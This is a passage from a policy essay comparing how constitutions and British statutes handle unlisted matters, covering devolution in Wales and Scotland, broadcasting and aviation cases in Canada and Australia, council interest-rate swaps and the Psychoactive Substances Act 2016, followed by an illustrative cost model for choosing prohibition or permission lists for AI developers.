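A government worried about losing control of new matters can also try to reserve everything it might want. Critics thought that the UK government had done this in Wales. In *The Wales Act*, a comment for the think tank Institute for Government, Kellam writes that the Welsh list, Schedule 7A, runs to 200 sections. He quotes academics who said that it "lacks any principled justification" for its reservations, especially compared with the arrangements in Scotland and Northern Ireland.

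The House of Lords Constitution Committee welcomed the move to a reserved-powers model but found that the Wales Bill "undermines its key advantages", as quoted in Public Law for Everyone's *House of Lords Constitution Committee reports on Wales Bill* (2016). The Committee thought the model should give a devolved legislature room to make laws and divide powers fairly simply. A Welsh Assembly committee also complained about the number and detail of the reservations, according to Senedd Research's *Not a "lasting and durable settlement"* (2016). The UK government had shortened the list after criticism of its first draft, but the Assembly committee found that in many cases the government had simply grouped several powers together, according to Senedd's *New Wales Bill will not deliver a lasting settlement*.

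Alun Cairns, the Welsh Secretary, defended the new model as a way to end "the constant squabbles over where powers lie". He had a point, since a reservation at least makes clear to both governments who controls a subject that the earlier law did not mention. The UK government also had reason to reserve more civil and criminal law in Wales than in Scotland, because Wales shares a legal system with England.

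Uniformity across the UK can't explain everything on the list. The Scottish Parliament already had the power to set minimum alcohol prices and had passed a law on them in 2012, but the new Welsh list appeared to take the same subject away from the Assembly. Kellam reports that the Welsh Government made sure its own pricing bill was far enough advanced before April 2018 to avoid a challenge under the new rules. The House of Lords Constitution Committee complained in *Lack of clarity in Wales Bill risks future litigation and further legislation* that the government had given no clear rationale for the scope of the powers it was devolving.

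A long list also protects less against new matters than its length suggests, because detailed entries cover only what officials already have in mind. Westminster's control over AI in Scotland comes mostly from a few short phrases, such as "product safety and liability", that the drafters wrote for other purposes. Hundreds of specific prohibitions on AI developers would have the same weakness, but a few broad ones would leave developers less sure what they were allowed to do until a court or regulator had interpreted them.

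## Does it matter where a constitution puts the unlisted powers?

Canada's constitution gives unlisted matters to the central parliament, and Australia's leaves them to the states. Both constitutions predate broadcasting and aeroplanes, so each country later had to decide which level of government controlled them. If the default rule settled such questions, the central government would have gained control of both technologies in Canada and neither in Australia. It did gain both in Canada, but in Australia it gained broadcasting too and had serious difficulty only with aviation.

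Canada's British North America Act 1867 lists the powers of the central Parliament in section 91 and those of the provinces, including the very broad "property and civil rights", in section 92. The opening words of section 91 also give Parliament the residue, by letting it legislate for the "peace, order, and good government" of Canada on anything that section 92 does not give the provinces. The Australian Constitution of 1901 works more like Scotland's arrangement. Section 51 lists the subjects on which the central (Commonwealth) Parliament can legislate, and the states keep what is left. But unlike Westminster, the Commonwealth cannot add to its list by itself. It has to win a referendum or ask the states to refer a power to it.

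### Broadcasting

By the early 1930s half a million Canadians were paying a $1 annual licence fee for radio, according to History of Canadian Broadcasting's *The Birth and Death of The Canadian Radio Broadcasting Commission (1932-1936)*, and campaigners wanted a national public broadcaster. Quebec and other provinces disputed the federal government's right to control radio. They lost in the Supreme Court of Canada in 1931, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past's *Radio in Canada*, and appealed to the Privy Council in London, then Canada's final court. In February 1932 the Privy Council also ruled for the federal government, in a case known as the Radio Reference.

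The Privy Council relied partly on Parliament's residual power. Canada had signed an international radio convention in its own name in 1927, and neither list mentioned treaties of that kind, so the opening words of section 91 gave Parliament the job of carrying it out. But the Privy Council also found that a listed power covered radio. Section 92 gives the provinces control of local works, except for "telegraphs" and other undertakings that connect one province with another, which go to Parliament. Viscount Dunedin held that broadcasting came within both phrases, since "telegraph" originally meant any apparatus for sending messages to a distance. On that argument, Parliament would have controlled radio even if the provinces had held the residual power. Parliament passed a broadcasting Act in May, and *Documents of Canadian Broadcasting* (Bird, 1988) reprints it with the judgment.

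The Australian test case began in September 1934, when inspectors found an unlicensed wireless set at Dulcie Williams's home in Surry Hills, Sydney. A magistrate fined her £1. She argued that the Commonwealth had no power over broadcasting. The most likely source of such a power was section 51(v) of the constitution, which covers "postal, telegraphic, telephonic, and other like services". The government's lawyers had already relied on that section in 1929, when a Sydney newspaper publicised doubts about the power (Australian Government Solicitor, *Opinion Number. 1453*).

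In the High Court of Australia case *The King against Brislan; Ex parte Williams* (1935), Williams's counsel argued that the post, the telegraph and the telephone all let one person send a private message to another, while someone with a wireless set can only listen. Five of the six judges rejected this argument, for different reasons. Chief Justice Latham thought broadcasting was already a telephonic service. Even if it wasn't, he thought it was a "like" service, because the named services shared the function of communication and any new form of communication could qualify too. Justice Starke instead looked for likeness in the means of communication, which here was electrical transmission.

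Justices Rich and Evatt also classed broadcasting as telephonic, and treated the phrase "other like services" mainly as evidence that the drafters wanted the power to grow. The United States Constitution had given Congress power over "post offices and post roads", and in the 1870s a telegraph company went to court over whether that covered the electric telegraph. The court held that it did, but the Australian drafters wrote a wider phrase to avoid a similar dispute.

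Justice Dixon dissented. He agreed that "other like services" covered inventions nobody had thought of in the 1890s, provided that they let individuals communicate with one another, but he thought a broadcast was closer to a public performance. In his view, the word "like" limited the power to services with the features that the three named services shared, so he treated the phrase as partly a restriction and not just as permission to add new services, as the majority had. His reading is arguably the more natural one. The drafters had settled that new services could join the list, but the judges still had to decide what a new service must resemble, and in what respect.

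Television raised less doubt. In *Jones v Commonwealth (No 2)* (1965), a dispute over land the Commonwealth had taken for the studios of the Australian Broadcasting Commission, both sides accepted that transmitting television was a like service. According to Miller's *The Commonwealth Broadcasting Power and Defamation by Radio or Television*, they disagreed about programmes. The Commission made them and the Postmaster-General's Department transmitted them, so the plaintiff argued that the Commission provided no communication service. Justice Menzies agreed, but the majority held that the power extended to choosing who used the service and preparing what it carried.

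Davies (*Federal Law Review*, 1965) thought the majority had treated the question too lightly. He suggested that, on its logic, the Commonwealth could publish novels, post them to people who had paid a reader's fee, and call this a postal service. He felt sure the court would have rejected that, but found it hard to say how the Broadcasting Commission differed. Miller found a possible limit to the power in the law of defamation. In 1956 the Commonwealth had declared that a broadcast counts as publication in permanent form, so that slander on the radio would be actionable as libel. Miller doubted that a power over broadcasting extended that far.

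### Aviation

Neither country's list of powers mentioned anything much like flying. Canada first settled the question through a treaty. The British Empire had joined the 1919 Paris convention on air navigation, and section 132 of the 1867 Act gives the Canadian Parliament the powers it needs to perform obligations under the Empire's treaties. The Privy Council's *In re The Regulation and Control of Aeronautics in Canada* (1931) listed section 132 first among its grounds, which also included the subject's national importance, and concluded that the "whole field" of legislation on aerial navigation belonged to the federal Parliament.

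In 1937 the Privy Council held, in a case about labour treaties, that section 132 did not apply to treaties Canada made in its own right. The Chicago Convention of 1944, which replaced the Paris one, was such a treaty, so that ground no longer applied. The question returned to court after the municipality of West St Paul, Manitoba, used a provincial statute to ban aerodromes from an area where Konrad and Holmfridur Johannesson had an option on land for an air strip. Manitoba's lawyers argued that the 1931 ruling had rested on the old treaty power alone, and that deciding where an airport may go is zoning, a matter of property and civil rights. The Manitoba courts upheld the ban.

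In *Johannesson v. Rural Municipality of West St Paul* (1951), the Supreme Court of Canada reversed the lower courts and held that only Parliament could regulate aeronautics. The judges relied mainly on the residual power, treating aviation as a matter of national concern. Of the Canadian decisions, this one relied most on that power, and it has lasted. When a Quebec municipality tried to stop flights from a lake, the Supreme Court again put aerodromes under "peace, order and good government", by seven votes to two, according to WeirFoulds' *Constitutional Law Division of Powers Aerodromes*. But COPA's *Federal Aeronautics Power* (2022), a primer by a pilots' association, complains that provinces and municipalities keep testing the boundaries even where the courts have repeatedly ruled against them.

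Australia's governments knew early that the Commonwealth might lack the power to regulate aviation. Four of the six states passed Acts referring aviation to it, with some reservations, but only Tasmania ever brought its Act into operation. The Commonwealth still applied one set of regulations to all civil flying from 1921.

Four days after the inspectors called on Dulcie Williams, a pilot named Henry Goya Henry made several short flights near Mascot aerodrome, in the same city, while his licence was suspended. He never left New South Wales. In *The King against Burgess; Ex parte Henry* (1936), the High Court of Australia held that the Commonwealth had no general control over civil aviation. It could make rules to carry out the Paris convention under its power over "external affairs", but four of the five judges held the regulations invalid because they departed from the convention in places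 and so did not give effect to it. Henry's counsel had pointed to differences as small as the colours of signal flags. A press report from that November, in the newspaper archive Papers Past, described the federal authorities as "perturbed".

The ruling gave the states control over local flights, but in any state without its own air law, pilots like Henry benefited. An AI developer would benefit in much the same way if a court struck down the only rules on its work while governments were still arguing about who should write new ones.

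The Commonwealth then asked voters for a new power over air navigation and aircraft. In the referendum of March 1937 about 54 per cent voted yes, but the proposal won a majority in only two states, Victoria and Queensland, and it needed four. Without the new power, ministers issued new regulations that kept closer to the convention. Henry challenged those as well and lost, in High Court of Australia's *The King against Poole and Another; Ex parte Henry [No. 2]* (1939). The states also agreed to pass uniform Acts that applied the Commonwealth's rules to flights within their borders. This arrangement worked tolerably well, but it depended on every state's continued agreement.

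New South Wales ended the agreement in 1964. To increase competition on local routes, it cancelled an airline's licence to fly between Sydney and Dubbo and offered the route to a rival. The Commonwealth had just extended its regulations to every flight in the country, and it refused to license the rival. Five of the seven High Court judges upheld the Commonwealth's safety licensing under its power over trade between the states, as Armstrong (1965) explains in *Airlines of New South Wales Pty Limited v. New South Wales*. The power had not changed since Henry's case, but there were now so many large, fast aircraft in the same sky that a badly run local flight could endanger an interstate one. Protecting interstate flights therefore meant controlling local flights too.

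The same reasoning limited what the Commonwealth gained. A local service could affect an interstate airline's profits, but that did not give the Commonwealth power over the local service. New South Wales could still decide which airline flew to Dubbo, and the Commonwealth could still refuse that airline's aircraft on safety grounds. As Armstrong notes, the judgment left the deadlock over the route unresolved.

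| Technology | Who held the residue | Basis for central control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcasting in Canada | The centre | "Telegraphs", and the residue for the radio convention | Central control in 1932 |
| Broadcasting in Australia | The states | "Telephonic, and other like services" | Central control in 1935, extended to making television programmes in 1965 |
| Aviation in Canada | The centre | The Empire treaty power, then the residue | Central control in 1931, confirmed in 1951 |
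| Aviation in Australia | The states | External affairs, then interstate trade | Central control of safety within states in 1965, with routes left to the states |

### Defaults or broad heads?

Alan Trench and other academics who worked on Welsh devolution expected it to matter who holds the unlisted powers, because a central government with only a list of powers has to find one that covers the law it wants to make, and courts may read that power narrowly. Both happened in *Burgess*. The Commonwealth had to find a listed power to support its air regulations, the best one available was about treaties, and the judges held the Commonwealth closely to the treaty's terms.

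*Brislan* fits the second prediction badly. The states held the unlisted powers, yet the court read the Commonwealth's listed power about as widely as it could. Miller attributes this to the drafting, since the words "other like services" favour a generous reading. A law-journal article excerpted in vLex's *Jones v Commonwealth (No 1 & 2)* (1965) likewise says that the "history and wording of this power invited such an approach". The court's habits also mattered, because in 1920 the High Court had abandoned its doctrine of reading Commonwealth powers narrowly to protect the states' unlisted powers.

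Canadian judges often read the centre's powers more narrowly, even though it held the residual powers. In 1936, the year of Henry's case, the Supreme Court of Canada (1936) struck down a national scheme for marketing farm products because it also regulated purely local trade, which the power over "peace, order and good government" did not authorise. The provinces' power over "property and civil rights" left the centre with much less than the wording of section 91 suggests.

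One way to weigh the two claims is to imagine that Canada and Australia had swapped defaults and kept everything else. Broadcasting would probably have come out the same in both countries, because each had a listed power over telegraphs that a willing court could stretch, but aviation would not. A Canadian Parliament without the residual power might well have lost the Johannessons' case once the old treaty power had gone, and an Australian Parliament with it would not have needed a referendum. Most cases therefore seem to depend on how broad the listed powers are and how courts tend to read them, as they do for AI in the UK, and the default decides the cases that no listed power fits. Four outcomes in two countries with closely related legal traditions are thin support for a general rule, but they do suggest that a bad fit can cause long delays. The Commonwealth passed its first air navigation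 Act in 1920 and did not get secure control of safety on local flights for 45 years.

The result also depended on how willing the holder of the residual powers was to defend them. Dixon remarked in *Brislan* that no state had come to court to defend its rights over broadcasting, and that the states seemed "well content" to let the Commonwealth act. New South Wales did argue against the Commonwealth in Henry's case. A company whose product depends on a narrow reading of the list is more likely to object, as New South Wales did.

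## What happened when British laws reversed their default?

Parliament has reversed defaults in both directions. English councils used to have only the powers that statutes gave them, but since 2012 they have been able to do almost anything a private person can. Drug law made the opposite change in 2016. Before then, a shop could generally sell a recreational drug that was not on the banned list, but now it may sell only those that the law exempts.

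### Councils and interest-rate swaps

An interest-rate swap is a contract in which two parties exchange interest payments on a sum that neither lends the other. Suppose a bank agrees to pay a council 10 per cent a year on £10 million, and the council agrees to pay the bank whatever the market rate is. If the market rate is 8 per cent, the bank owes the council £200,000 for the year. If it is 13 per cent, the council owes the bank £300,000. A council can use such contracts to steady the cost of its debts or to bet on interest rates.

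The Local Government Act 1972, the main statute on council powers, did not mention swaps because the swap market began only in about 1981. Councils relied on section 111 of the Act, which let them do things incidental to their functions. The Bank of England's *Local authority swaps* (1991) reports that about 130 councils had dealt with about 80 banks by February 1989, and that nobody expressed doubts about the councils' powers until 1987.

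Swaps appealed to councils partly as a source of cash. The government had capped the local taxes that some councils could raise, and some swaps gave those councils money upfront outside the statutory controls, as the House of Lords explained in *Westdeutsche Landesbank Girozentrale v. Islington London Borough Council* (1996). In June 1987 a German bank paid Islington £2.5 million at the start of a swap. The payment worked much like a loan but did not count as one under the borrowing rules.

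The London council of Hammersmith and Fulham went much further than the others. According to Braithwaite's *Thirty years of ultra vires* (2018), it had £390 million of debt but entered into nearly 600 contracts, with notional sums totalling about £6 billion. Most of these paid off only if interest rates fell, and rates rose sharply in 1988. The council stopped paying in February 1989. *The Municipal Bond Derivative Market* puts the default at over £200 million, at the time the largest in the world in that kind of market. The council's auditor asked the courts to declare the swaps unlawful, and the council, which would not have to pay if they were void, supported him.

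The first court held all the swaps unlawful. The Court of Appeal thought some could be lawful as part of managing existing debts. In January 1991 the House of Lords, in *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham London Borough Council and Others* (1991), restored the first ruling. Lord Templeman applied the same rule that later defeated Somerset's ban on stag hunting. Councils had a power to borrow, but he did not accept that swaps were incidental to it, and he noted that Parliament had expressly given building societies a power to make them. Every council's swaps were therefore void, including the cautious ones.

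The banks could not collect what Hammersmith owed them, so its local taxpayers did not have to pay. Councils that had made money had to pay it back. One council had received £384,409 more than it paid out on a five-year swap that ended in September 1987, and the bank recovered the difference more than ten years later, according to a judgment on BAILII, a free database of case law. Another bank sought £811,208 from four councils under swaps that had also run to the end, and the House of Lords ruled for it in *Kleinwort Benson Ltd. v. Lincoln City Council* (1998). Over 200 lawsuits were under way by the autumn of 1991. The Bank of England complained that unwinding the contracts was arbitrary, because it penalised councils that had used swaps sensibly and left banks exposed to risks they had used the swaps to offset. Ministers considered legislation but decided not to change the parties' obligations,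 according to Hansard (1991).

In this case, the old default protected taxpayers from a reckless council and caught a way of raising cash that the specific controls on borrowing had missed. But it restrained nobody for most of the 1980s, because councils did not need approval before signing a contract. Much of the cost came from that delay. A test case in 1983 would probably have reached the same result when there were few contracts to unwind. If a legislature gave AI developers a permission list and left the courts to enforce it afterwards, a developer could likewise sell an unlisted service for years before anyone found out whether it was lawful. Its customers would then bear some of the cost.

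### The general power of competence

Parliament first tried smaller changes. An Act of 1997 introduced certificates for council contracts and a way to settle compensation if a court later struck down a contract, as Local Government Lawyer describes. An Act of 2000 gave councils a broad power to promote the well-being of their areas. They rarely used it, according to the Department for Communities and Local Government's *Localism Bill* (2011), an assessment of the next reform. In 2009 the Court of Appeal put the power's scope in doubt by holding that it did not let London councils set up their own mutual insurance company.

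The Localism Act 2011 went further. Section 1 gives councils in England a "general power of competence", which lets them do "anything that individuals generally may do", even if no public body has the power to do anything like it. The Act's official notes say that councils may use the power in innovative ways. Ministers brought the power into force early, in February 2012, about a week after a High Court judge held that Bideford Town Council, in Devon, had no power to include prayers in its formal meetings. Councils in Wales and Northern Ireland now have a similar power, according to the House of Commons Library's *The General Power of Competence* (2021).

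Sections 2 to 4 limit the general power. Restrictions in older statutes still apply where they overlap with it. A council that charges for an optional service under the power can only recover its costs, and it must use a company for anything it does for a commercial purpose. The power also gives a council no new authority over its residents, because it only lets the council do what a private person can do, and a private person cannot tax other people or make by-laws.

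It is still uncertain whether the new power covers swaps. Plymouth's council later used one to fix the cost of its variable-rate debt, and the solicitors Waller and Dorling, in *Interest rate swaps*, think it arguably had the power to do so. The head of CIPFA, the professional body for public finance accountants, said it did not. Waller and Dorling say that banks' lawyers usually insist on an express power to make swaps, even when the other party is a company whose constitution allows it to do anything, and they expect these lawyers to be just as wary of the councils' general power. So the banks, having lost money once, may keep asking for an express power even though the law no longer requires one.

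Several councils have since lost heavily on commercial investments. Thurrock, in Essex, borrowed to buy bonds from a solar-farm business and announced in December 2022 that it could not balance its budget. Woking, in Surrey, lent large sums to companies it wholly or partly owned and made a similar announcement in June 2023, with a deficit of about £1.2 billion.

Councils already had the main powers they needed for these investments before the 2011 reform. The Local Government Act 2003 lets them borrow and invest for any purpose relevant to their functions, or for the prudent management of their finances. Thurrock's bonds look like investments of that kind. Woking's case is less clear. A council could use the general power to set up and support a company, but Woking had founded its energy company in 1999. Councils could also borrow cheaply from central government in these years, while their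 grants were shrinking. They might well have made much the same investments under the old default.

### Small changes to listed drugs

The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 controls the drugs named or described in its schedules. A chemist could alter a listed molecule slightly, so that it still had much the same effect but no longer matched any entry. Shops then sold the result openly as a "legal high". The Court of Appeal, in *Chapman & Ors, R v (Rev 1)* (2017), called the process of adding new drugs "cumbersome" and said it encouraged producers to keep altering their drugs to stay ahead.

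Synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate cannabis and are often sold as Spice, show how this worked. Ministers banned the first generation in 2009. Makers produced a second, which ministers banned in 2013, and then a third, which ministers banned in December 2016. Some of these entries described whole chemical families. From 2011, ministers could also ban a substance for a year while their advisers studied it. According to a Home Office forensic report (2018), the 1971 Act controlled more than 500 "new psychoactive substances", the official term for such drugs.

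The list was easy to evade because it described molecules, while customers wanted an effect. An AI law could have the same weakness. If it banned models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, a developer could stay just below the limit and look for another way to reach the same ability, since its customers would not care how much computing power had gone into the model.

### Banning the whole class

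The *Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* covers any substance that can affect a person's "mental functioning or emotional state" by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system, unless the substance is on a list of exemptions. The list includes alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food, medicines and drugs already controlled under the 1971 Act. Ministers can add exemptions with Parliament's approval. The Act bans making, supplying, importing and exporting non-exempt substances for people to take for their effects, with a maximum sentence of seven years. Possession for personal use is an offence only in prisons and other places of detention.

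For sellers, this is close to a permission list. A broad ban might have caught many harmless products, but the Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) found no evidence of harm to exempt trades, and ministers had not needed to change the exemptions. The requirement about purpose probably helped, because a shop that sells glue for use as an adhesive commits no offence.

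Open sales collapsed. Six months after the Act came into force in May 2016, police forces had counted 31 "head shops" (shops selling drug paraphernalia) that had closed and 332 retailers that had stopped selling the drugs. The National Crime Agency had identified 104 British websites selling them beforehand, and only 19 were still active after the ban. Three of those 19 remained by August 2017. Street dealers took over part of the trade, and sales on hidden websites continued. The Home Office review also compared several figures from before and after the change:

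| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People aged 16 to 59 in England and Wales who used these drugs in the past year | 0.7% (2015/16) | 0.4% (2016/17) |
| The same, aged 16 to 24 | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Related deaths in England and Wales | 42 (year to April 2016) | 30 (year to April 2017) |
| Related deaths in Scotland | 125 | 304 |
| Adults in treatment for these drugs in English prisons and other secure settings | 3,609 (2015/16) | 4,816 (2016/17) |
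| Newly identified substances in the UK | 8 (2015/16) | 8 (2016/17) |

The fall in use is the best evidence that the Act worked. Overall drug use did not fall at the same time, and the review concluded that the Act was the likely cause. But the survey did not cover homeless people or prisoners, and the problem in prisons seems to have got worse.

The deaths are much harder to interpret. There were so few in England and Wales that chance could explain the fall. Most of the Scottish increase involved etizolam, a sedative that people usually took with heroin, methadone or other drugs. A wider official count for England and Wales, which included some drugs already on the 1971 list, rose from 114 in 2015 to 123 in 2016, according to a minister's speech in Parallel Parliament's *Psychoactive Substances Debate* (2018). It then fell to 61 in 2017, as The Week's *What are legal highs and has the government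 ban worked?* reported. Someone could use different series to argue either that the Act had saved lives or that it had led to more deaths.

One of the Act's aims was to stop chemists from repeatedly inventing new drugs to get round the law. New substances kept appearing, and the review concluded that the Act had apparently failed in this aim. It suggested that makers still had a reason to avoid the heavier penalties of the 1971 Act, and that they also designed drugs to get round other countries' laws. However, eight substances a year is a small number to judge by, and a Welsh testing service found 73 of these drugs in the year after the ban, down from 128 the year before.

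The review could not separate the effect of the new default from the effects of other changes. The ban began across the whole UK at once, which left no region without it for comparison. In Scotland, police and other officials had already shut down most of the retail trade in October 2015. Telephone enquiries to the UK's poisons service about these drugs had already fallen from 669 to 464 in the year before the ban, and they fell to 143 in the year after. Ministers moved the third generation of synthetic cannabinoids onto the 1971 list seven months after the Act began, which may account for some of the later improvement. The shops closed when the general ban began, but many might also have closed if officials had updated the list faster and police had put the same effort into enforcing it.

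### What counts as psychoactive?

Under the 1971 Act a prosecutor has to prove that a substance is on the list, whereas the 2016 Act requires proof that it is psychoactive. For a new compound, this means laboratory tests and a statement from an expert witness. Scottish law requires corroboration, and officials did not have suitable evidence ready until May 2017, so Scotland had no prosecutions for the first year. By the end of 2017, or early 2018 in Scotland, there had been 272 prosecutions and 183 convictions in Britain under the 2016 Act. England and Wales had 215 of these prosecutions in 2017, compared with about 42,000 under the 1971 Act that year.

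Most of the trouble in court concerned nitrous oxide, or laughing gas. Caterers use small canisters of it to whip cream, dentists use it as an anaesthetic, and other people inhale it from balloons. In August 2017 judges in Southwark and Taunton accepted that the gas was a medicine and therefore exempt, and the defendants were acquitted (Chemistry World, *Nitrous oxide causes UK drug law confusion*). The Home Office insisted that supplying it for its psychoactive effect was still illegal (The Pharmaceutical Journal, *Government says nitrous oxide is still illegal despite prosecution failures*).

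Four people convicted of intending to supply the gas then tried to appeal. One of them, Sonny Chapman, had 13,800 canisters in a storage unit and said they were for his catering business. The Court of Appeal rejected all four applications. It held that the same gas can be a medicine in a hospital but not at a music festival, depending on how people make, distribute and use it. The applicants had canisters from the catering trade and planned to supply them purely for recreational use.

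The defence also produced a late report from David Nutt, a professor who studies drugs and the brain. According to the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2017), he argued that nobody had proved nitrous oxide to be psychoactive in the Act's sense, largely because it affects the central nervous system only indirectly. The court refused to admit the report. In 2018 the Court of Appeal held in another case that the gas does meet the definition. Parliament had specifically meant the Act to cover the gas, but it took more than two years to settle whether it did.

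A law that defined AI models by what they can do, instead of how developers build them, would be harder to evade for the same reason the 2016 Act is, but it would also need reliable tests. Chemists had known about nitrous oxide since 1772, whereas a court deciding whether a new model can "substantially help" someone make a weapon would have much less evidence.

### Adding to the list again

Ministers kept adding drugs to the old list after the general ban took effect, because the 1971 Act makes possession an offence and allows longer sentences. In December 2016 their advisers recommended a temporary listing for etizolam. The minister refused because temporary listing would have removed the offence of possessing it in prison, which existed only under the 2016 Act. Etizolam went onto the permanent list in June 2017. The Home Office review found no evidence that the 2016 Act had slowed such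 decisions overall, but the Act at least complicated this one.

Nitrous oxide followed in November 2023, when it became a Class C drug and possessing it for recreational use became a crime. In January 2025 ministers listed the nitazenes, a group of very strong synthetic opioids, using a general chemical description meant to cover altered versions. The government has said in a written answer published by Parallel Parliament that it has no plans to change either Act substantially. The general ban lets police act against a new drug on the day it appears, while officials decide whether it is dangerous enough to list.

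## When is it safer to leave unlisted matters to the developer?

Under a prohibition list, developers can continue a harmful new activity until somebody amends the list, while a permission list delays even harmless activities until somebody approves them. Which default is better depends on how likely the activity is to do harm, how quickly and well the authorities handle it, and whether anyone can undo the damage.

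### The cost of each default

Suppose a developer wants to do something that no list mentions, such as selling a model that runs a company's computer systems without supervision. Nobody knows yet whether this is harmful. A legislature choosing between the two lists would need to estimate nine quantities. The last column of the table gives invented example values, with costs and benefits in units that could be a million pounds.

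| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the new activity is harmful | 0.05 |
| *h* | Harm per year, if it is harmful | 10 |
| *T* | Years until the legislature amends the list | 2 |
| *q* | Chance that a harmful activity causes an irreversible loss | 0 at first, then 0.1 |
| *K* | Size of the irreversible loss | 500 |
| *b* | Benefit per year, if the activity is harmless | 4 |
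| *A* | Years that an approval takes | 0.5 |
| *c* | Cost of the review | 0.1 |
| *m* | Share of harmful activities that reviewers wrongly approve | 0.2 |

Under a prohibition list the developer goes ahead at once. A harmless activity costs nothing. A harmful one does *h* of damage a year for *T* years, and it may also cause the loss *K* before anyone stops it. The expected cost of the prohibition list is:

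*p*(*hT* + *qK*)

Under a permission list the developer applies and waits. The review costs *c* whatever the result. If the activity is harmless, society goes without the benefit *b* for *A* years. If it is harmful, reviewers usually refuse it, but they let through a share *m*, which then does as much damage as it would under a prohibition list. The expected cost is:

*pm*(*hT* + *qK*) + (1 − *p*)*bA* + *c*

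The harmful activities that reviewers would miss do the same damage under either list, so that part cancels out. The permission list costs less when:

*p*(1 − *m*)(*hT* + *qK*) > (1 − *p*)*bA* + *c*

The left side is the damage that a review prevents, and the right side is the time and staff it uses up. If reviewers approve everything, *m* is 1 and the left side is zero, so the permission list only causes delay.

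### An example

The first case is an activity that cannot cause an irreversible loss. The left side is 0.05 × 0.8 × 20, or 0.8. The right side is 0.95 × 4 × 0.5 + 0.1, or 2.0. The prohibition list is therefore the better choice, even though the activity would do 20 million pounds of damage if it turned out to be harmful.

Now suppose that a harmful activity has a one-in-ten chance of causing a loss of 500. This adds 50 to the expected damage, so the left side becomes 0.05 × 0.8 × 70, or 2.8. The right side is still 2.0, so the permission list is now the better choice, even though the overall chance of the added loss is one in 200.

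These numbers are invented, so they prove nothing about real AI models, but they show which estimates matter. Without the irreversible loss, the permission list is better only if amending the reserved list takes more than five years. Changing the Scottish list for the assisted dying bill took about 17 months, although the gap for Antarctica lasted 13 years. With the irreversible loss, the permission list is no longer better if approvals take longer than about eight and a half months, or if reviewers miss more than 43 per cent of harmful activities.

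Two people could agree on all of this and still want different defaults, because one thinks *q* is 0.1 and the other thinks it is 0.01. In the example, the answer changes when *q* is 0.06. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate *q*, so I suspect that much of the disagreement about defaults comes from disagreement about *q* and *K*.

### What the model leaves out

The model includes the delay before reviewers approve a harmless activity, but not the chance that they refuse it. If they refused one harmless activity in ten, keeping it off the market for ten more years, the expected loss from the permission list would rise by 3.8, enough to reverse the result again. Officials may well make this mistake often, because the public will blame them for a disaster they allowed but seldom hears about a useful product they stopped.

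The model treats the choice as all or nothing, although people learn about a technology as they use it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) studies how fast an economy should adopt a technology such as generative AI while it is still learning about the risks. It finds that adoption should start slowly and then speed up, and that companies left to themselves adopt at the wrong pace when they do not bear all the damage they cause. A more productive technology should spread more slowly if the damage is large and grows with its productivity. But these results depend on how the learning happens. If harms show up only when people use a product, the regulator learns very little from a long wait.

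The developer may also know more than the regulator. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) looked for the rule with the best guaranteed result, whatever a developer might privately learn about the harms and benefits of its technology. The rule they found leaves research and development untaxed up to a hard quota and allows none beyond it. This lets the developer respond freely to bad news below the quota, while protecting against a developer that keeps growing more optimistic on weak evidence. If the regulator is learning too, it should adjust the quota as it learns. Applied to reserved lists, this means the developer decides unlisted matters up to a limit and loses that power beyond it, so the limit must be something that somebody can measure.

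The model also omits liability. A developer that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to drop a dangerous product before release, which lowers *p* under either list. But *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which recommends liability rules for frontier AI, accepts that tort law cannot prevent all harms because it acts after the event, and that regulation is needed as well. A company also cannot pay more than its assets and insurance cover, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest when *K* is very large.

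According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), even sophisticated advance reviews cannot reliably anticipate harms that appear only once people are using a system. If so, 0.2 is too low a value for *m*. At 0.5 the left side of the second example falls to 1.75, and the prohibition list is the better choice despite the irreversible loss. A high *K* therefore justifies a permission list only if reviewers can also recognise the danger.

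### Is a company like a parliament?

The Scottish Parliament has held power over unlisted matters since 1999 without disaster, but this is weak evidence that a company could safely do the same, because the Parliament and a company differ in the model's *T*, *q* and *K*.

A Scottish bill goes through public debate and several votes. When it is introduced, its sponsor must state that it is within the Scottish Parliament's powers, and the Presiding Officer must give a separate view on the same question. After the final vote, the *Scotland Act 1998* gives law officers of the UK and Scottish governments four weeks to refer the bill to the UK Supreme Court. The bill cannot become law while they can still refer it or while the court is considering a reference. A UK minister can also block a bill by order, with stated reasons, on grounds such as national security or harm to how the law on reserved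 matters works.

These checks can stop a bill before it has any effect, in which case *T* is effectively zero. In March 2021 the Scottish Parliament passed two bills to write international agreements into Scots law, one on children's rights and the other on local government. The Law Society of Scotland's *The Scotland Act 1998 and the Supreme Court* explains that UK law officers referred both bills to the Supreme Court, which found them outside the Parliament's competence.

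If the Scottish Parliament enacts an invalid provision, it "is not law", and a court can refuse to apply it. Westminster can also override a valid provision, but it has to do so deliberately, because adding a subject to the reserved list does not normally cancel Scottish Acts already in force on that subject.

A developer can act without any of this. Unless a law requires disclosure, the developer need not announce that it is training a model or explain how its own staff use one. The harm may then continue for a long time before anyone proposes an amendment, and *T* has to include that time. A company can also release a product in many countries on the same day. If it publishes a model's parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model, nobody can recall the copies. A court can strip an invalid Act of its effect by declaring it invalid, but ruling that a release was unlawful does not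 stop the model from working.

Parliaments can do irreversible harm too. A badly drafted assisted dying law could lead to deaths that no repeal would undo. But such deaths would happen one at a time under a published law, and the legislature could change it after the first few.

The Scottish waiting period is a mild form of advance review. If a regulator had four weeks, instead of six months, to object to an unlisted activity, the loss from the review in the example without an irreversible loss would fall from 2.0 to about 0.4. The review would then be worth having if it caught two in five harmful activities. In Scotland, the four weeks cover only the law officers' decision whether to refer a bill, which they can make with the whole text available. The Act sets no deadline for the court's ruling, and the bill waits until the court rules. It is much less certain that anyone could find two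 in five of the dangers in a new AI model within four weeks.

### Who has a claim to decide?

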